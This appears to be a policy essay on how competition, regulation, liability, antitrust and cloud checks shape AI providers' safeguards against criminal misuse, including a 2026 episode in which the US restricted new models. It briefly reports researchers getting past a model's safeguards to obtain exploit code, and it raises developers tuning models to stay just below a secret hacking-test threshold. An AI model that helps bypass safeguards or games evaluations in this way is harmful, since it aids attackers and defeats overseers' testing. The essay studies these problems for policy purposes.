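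This works only if nobody sells from beyond the law's reach. If a foreign company offers an equally good model without the filter at $2.30, the regulated providers have to cut their price to $2.00 to compete, and they lose 10 cents an hour again. Customers can also avoid the filter by downloading an open-weight model. The law would still affect customers who can't use these alternatives, such as a bank that needs a domestic supplier, but such customers are rarely dangerous.

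The same duties can also burden small providers more than large ones, because a vetting team costs a small provider far more per sale. Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules increase investment in safety, but that strict ones reduce profits and may drive a provider out of the market.

The European Union's AI Act already sets common rules. It puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and RUSI stresses that its powers to do so are published. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

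Because the fine depends on revenue, it can deter companies with thin margins, which have few future profits to protect. The maximum fine would wipe out a year's gross profit for a company with a 3% gross margin, which is what Zhipu's API made in 2024. The Act also covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU, and its exemptions for open models don't apply to those with systemic risk. But if the Commission orders a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

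The Act leaves developers much freedom to choose their safeguards, and American state laws leave even more. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish and implement safety frameworks. Such a law can stop a company from quietly breaking its promises when competition increases. But it doesn't set the same minimum for every company, because a company can reduce its obligations by promising less.

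Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

The FRONTIER Act began as a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned into a bill in July. That version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the original draft the best federal proposal so far but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful overall. The revised bill drops the override. It sets no binding federal safety standards,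 so it might stop the most dangerous releases without requiring any particular filter on the rest.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. For American open-weight models, this suits the problem better than requiring developers to monitor users, because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. The act wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

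Any approval system also needs enough inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one blueprint for regulation, warns that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI, the government's testing centre, can keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that, with about five leading laboratories, government testing might be faster to set up than a private testing industry, and more independent.

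### How the US government took control of access in 2026

While Congress debated, the Trump administration began deciding who could use some new models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
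| 26 June | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers |
| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public with the government's approval |
| 3 August | The White House had finished its voluntary testing framework but would not publish it |

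The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. They could also volunteer to choose those partners with the government. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

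Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government imposed the ban after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the ban prevented little harm, because attackers already had substitutes. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it had some support from Alex Stamos, a former security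 chief at Facebook. After reviewing an analysis of the Amazon research, he said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the ban, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. It returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July with the extra filter described earlier, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud customers had to wait longer. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government in exchange for the end of the licence requirement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

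OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before launch and agreed to begin with a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this arrangement becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and ordinary users. But the company called the limit the quickest realistic way to a wider release, which followed 13 days later.

### How voluntary is a request from the government?

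OpenAI's limit was voluntary in that no law or order required it. But the government requested it two weeks after forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to fear what would happen if it declined. RUSI notes that what companies offer voluntarily "can also be commanded".

Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, existing or new. It may not have needed one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order produced an involuntary licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Their agreement is more persuasive because the two think tanks rarely agree about regulation.

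Altman described a more cooperative process, telling CNBC that officials had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve in a "collaborative back and forth" (Quartz, 2026). But he will need the same officials' goodwill for future models, and he confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake.

This makes later restrictions on new American models poor evidence about the effects of scarcity. A laboratory might keep a model from the public because it has too few chips, because it fears misuse, or because it doesn't want to receive the next directive. Government pressure can keep a restriction in place even in a crowded market, but only while officials want the restriction. The same government punished Anthropic for refusing military uses, so its pressure does not always favour restraint.

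If the government restricts every leading American laboratory at once, a refused customer cannot move to another of them. Open-weight models are the other obvious substitute, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework does not apply to them. This exemption matters little during a 30-day preview, because open models take months to catch up, but it would matter a lot if the government tried to restrict an ability permanently.

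The secrecy of the framework also drew criticism. When the White House announced that the framework was complete, it would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It still had not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties such as which models it covered. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules. A left-right coalition was calling for publication.

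There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to stay just below the threshold. Secret criteria for trusted partners are harder to justify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, yet applicants had no clear rules to follow. Trahan complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got access.

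The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do. The assessments could stay classified, but a hospital or small bank could find out whether it qualified as a trusted partner.

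### Who pays when a criminal misuses a model?

Liability would make providers pay for some of the harm that currently falls on strangers. It would give a provider a reason to refuse to serve a criminal even if the criminal then went to a rival, because the rival would face the lawsuit instead. Of all the options, liability comes closest to replacing the future profits that made a firm with market power careful.

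Victims have trouble winning such cases today. They have to find out which model the criminal used, show that the provider was careless and persuade a court that the criminal's choice doesn't relieve the provider of responsibility. If they succeed 5% of the time, a criminal with a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage represents $5,000 of expected liability. That is enough to make a provider refuse a criminal it has already identified. But if only one customer in 10,000 is such a criminal, the expected liability averages 50 cents per customer, which would justify a cheap filter but not a $50 review.

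| Damage from a successful attack | Expected liability per customer | Is a $50 review worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.50 | No |
| $1 billion | $50 | Just |
| $10 billion, and the provider can pay it all | $500 | Yes |
| $10 billion, and the provider can pay only $1 billion | $50 | Just |

In the last row, the provider would go bankrupt before paying for most of the damage, so it has no financial reason to worry about the rest. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. The problem gets worse when competition leaves providers with little money.

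Compulsory insurance could help by making providers pay a yearly premium for the risk of an unlikely disaster. If insurers charged less for good safeguards, a provider would save money by keeping them, however much competition it faced. But insurers would need to know how much each safeguard reduces losses, and they have little experience of large AI-assisted attacks. If they charged everyone the same, insurance could make providers more careless. Another model is American nuclear law, which requires every reactor operator to contribute if one of them has a very expensive accident, and so gives each a reason to watch the others.

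Most proposals are still vague about liability. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability for severe harms the backstop that would give other duties consequences, but notes that the blueprint it reviewed states this only as a principle. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might not cover an attack that a criminal deliberately requested, which is the central case of misuse.

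Open-weight models are again the hardest case. A victim may be unable to prove which copy a criminal used, and the developer may be in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. A strict liability rule could also make American developers stop publishing weights while foreign developers continued.

### What may competitors agree on?

Providers could agree to keep the same safeguards, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint refusal to serve a customer is therefore legally risky, even though each company may refuse that customer on its own.

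Under US antitrust law, safety is not a general defence for agreements that restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to keep prices high so they could afford safeguards would face the same objection.

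| Agreement between providers | Antitrust risk | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Share ways that attackers get around filters | Low | Make good filters cheaper for all members |
| Use a common scale for how serious these attacks are | Low, if each company decides how to respond | Make it easier to spot a careless company |
| Refuse everyone on a shared list | Higher, above all if the list includes competitors | Stop a criminal from trying each provider in turn |
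| Delay new models together | High without a legal exemption | Remove the penalty for waiting |

American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI companies have mostly kept to similar, legally safer forms of cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards, in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate attacks on a model's safeguards by how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and find.

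None of this obliges a company to refuse anyone. A shared list of customers to refuse would do more, but providers would have to choose the names carefully. A ransomware gang is an easy choice. A Chinese laboratory that copies Claude is also a competitor, so a joint refusal to sell to it could look like a boycott meant to protect market share. That risk would be lower if an independent body decided who goes on the list, using published criteria and allowing appeals.

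The coordinated slowdown that Amodei and Altman have called for would need more help from the government, because customers normally benefit when rivals race to release better products. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they take part in certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. Even an exempt agreement wouldn't bind developers that stayed out, such as Z.ai or Moonshot.

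### Could cloud and chip companies check customers instead?

An attacker who downloads a large model still needs computers to run it. Far fewer companies make advanced AI chips or run huge data centres than sell access to models, so checks by those companies might work for longer than checks by model providers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

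Identity checks make narrower restrictions possible. If the services selling Claude had already verified their customers' nationality in June 2026, Anthropic might have been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans. But identity checks also make it easier for a government to exclude people for reasons unrelated to safety.

Like model providers, cloud companies can refuse a suspicious customer at little cost only while other customers are waiting for capacity. Moving the check up the supply chain makes it more effective while there are few suppliers, but doesn't give cloud companies a reason to perform the check once capacity is ample, so the law would probably have to require it.

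A verified identity also reveals little about what a customer is doing. A security company and a criminal front company may rent the same kind of servers to run the same open-weight model, and the cloud company would have to inspect their work to tell them apart. Customers who handle medical records or trade secrets have good reasons to object to such inspection. Attackers can also use stolen accounts, resellers or foreign clouds to get around identity checks.

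Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and occupies about 160 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. That is too much for a gaming card, but some expensive desktop workstations can hold it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models small enough for a single gaming card matched the best models' earlier performance within about a year. A cloud check can therefore delay the spread of an ability among people without much money or hardware, but not for long. It remains more useful against anyone training a new model or running thousands of copies at once.

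### What cheaper filters can and can't solve

A provider can keep a safeguard that costs almost nothing to run without having a queue of customers or high profits. Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1% to computing costs, so even a provider with thin margins could afford to run similar ones.

Developing and testing a filter is still expensive. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs to search automatically for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that comes to about $1 million. This is about 10 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but about $105 per customer for a start-up with 10,000. Large companies could make filters affordable for small ones by sharing theirs.

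A filter's precision matters more than its running cost, because customers can leave over wrongly flagged requests even if the filter is free to run. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it accepted that the new filter would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. OpenAI tries to reduce false alarms by pausing a suspicious answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation. It also looks at an account's behaviour over time, because a persistent attacker and a security researcher may ask the same question. If filters become good enough that honest customers never notice them, competition will no longer give a provider a reason to remove them.

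Cheap filters solve the problem only for services that control the model, since anyone who downloads open weights can delete the filter. A company that hosts open-weight models for others could run a filter, and a law could require it to, but a criminal needs to find only one host without one. Cheap filters let providers keep safeguards without the spare demand and profits that used to support them, but users who are refused can now go elsewhere.

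### Restrict first, release later

A provider could also accept that its capability lead will end and use the time to prepare. It would give the model to defenders first, let them repair as much as they can, and release it more widely by the time attackers get something similar. This requires only a short lead.

The value of the lead depends on how quickly defenders work. If they repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have repaired 41% after five months and 47% after six. With enough staff to repair 20% a month, they would reach 67% in five months. Money for overworked software maintainers may therefore do more good than a longer restriction. Executive Order 14409 addresses part of the problem by setting up a clearinghouse that coordinates searches for flaws, confirms them and decides which to repair first.

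The policy needs an end date, or at least a published test for ending it. The order limits the government's exclusive preview to 30 days but sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can then keep a model to themselves. The partners may want to keep their advantage over competitors, and the provider may like charging a higher price. One sensible test is whether criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Once they can, further delay mostly holds back honest users, as OpenAI complained.

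A head start also helps less where defenders cannot issue a patch. Software companies can repair a flaw within days, but protecting people against a new pathogen may require vaccines, better ventilation and tighter control of laboratory supplies. A lead of a few months would end long before the new federal rules on DNA screening, for instance, take full effect in October 2027, 16 months after Anthropic released Fable 5.
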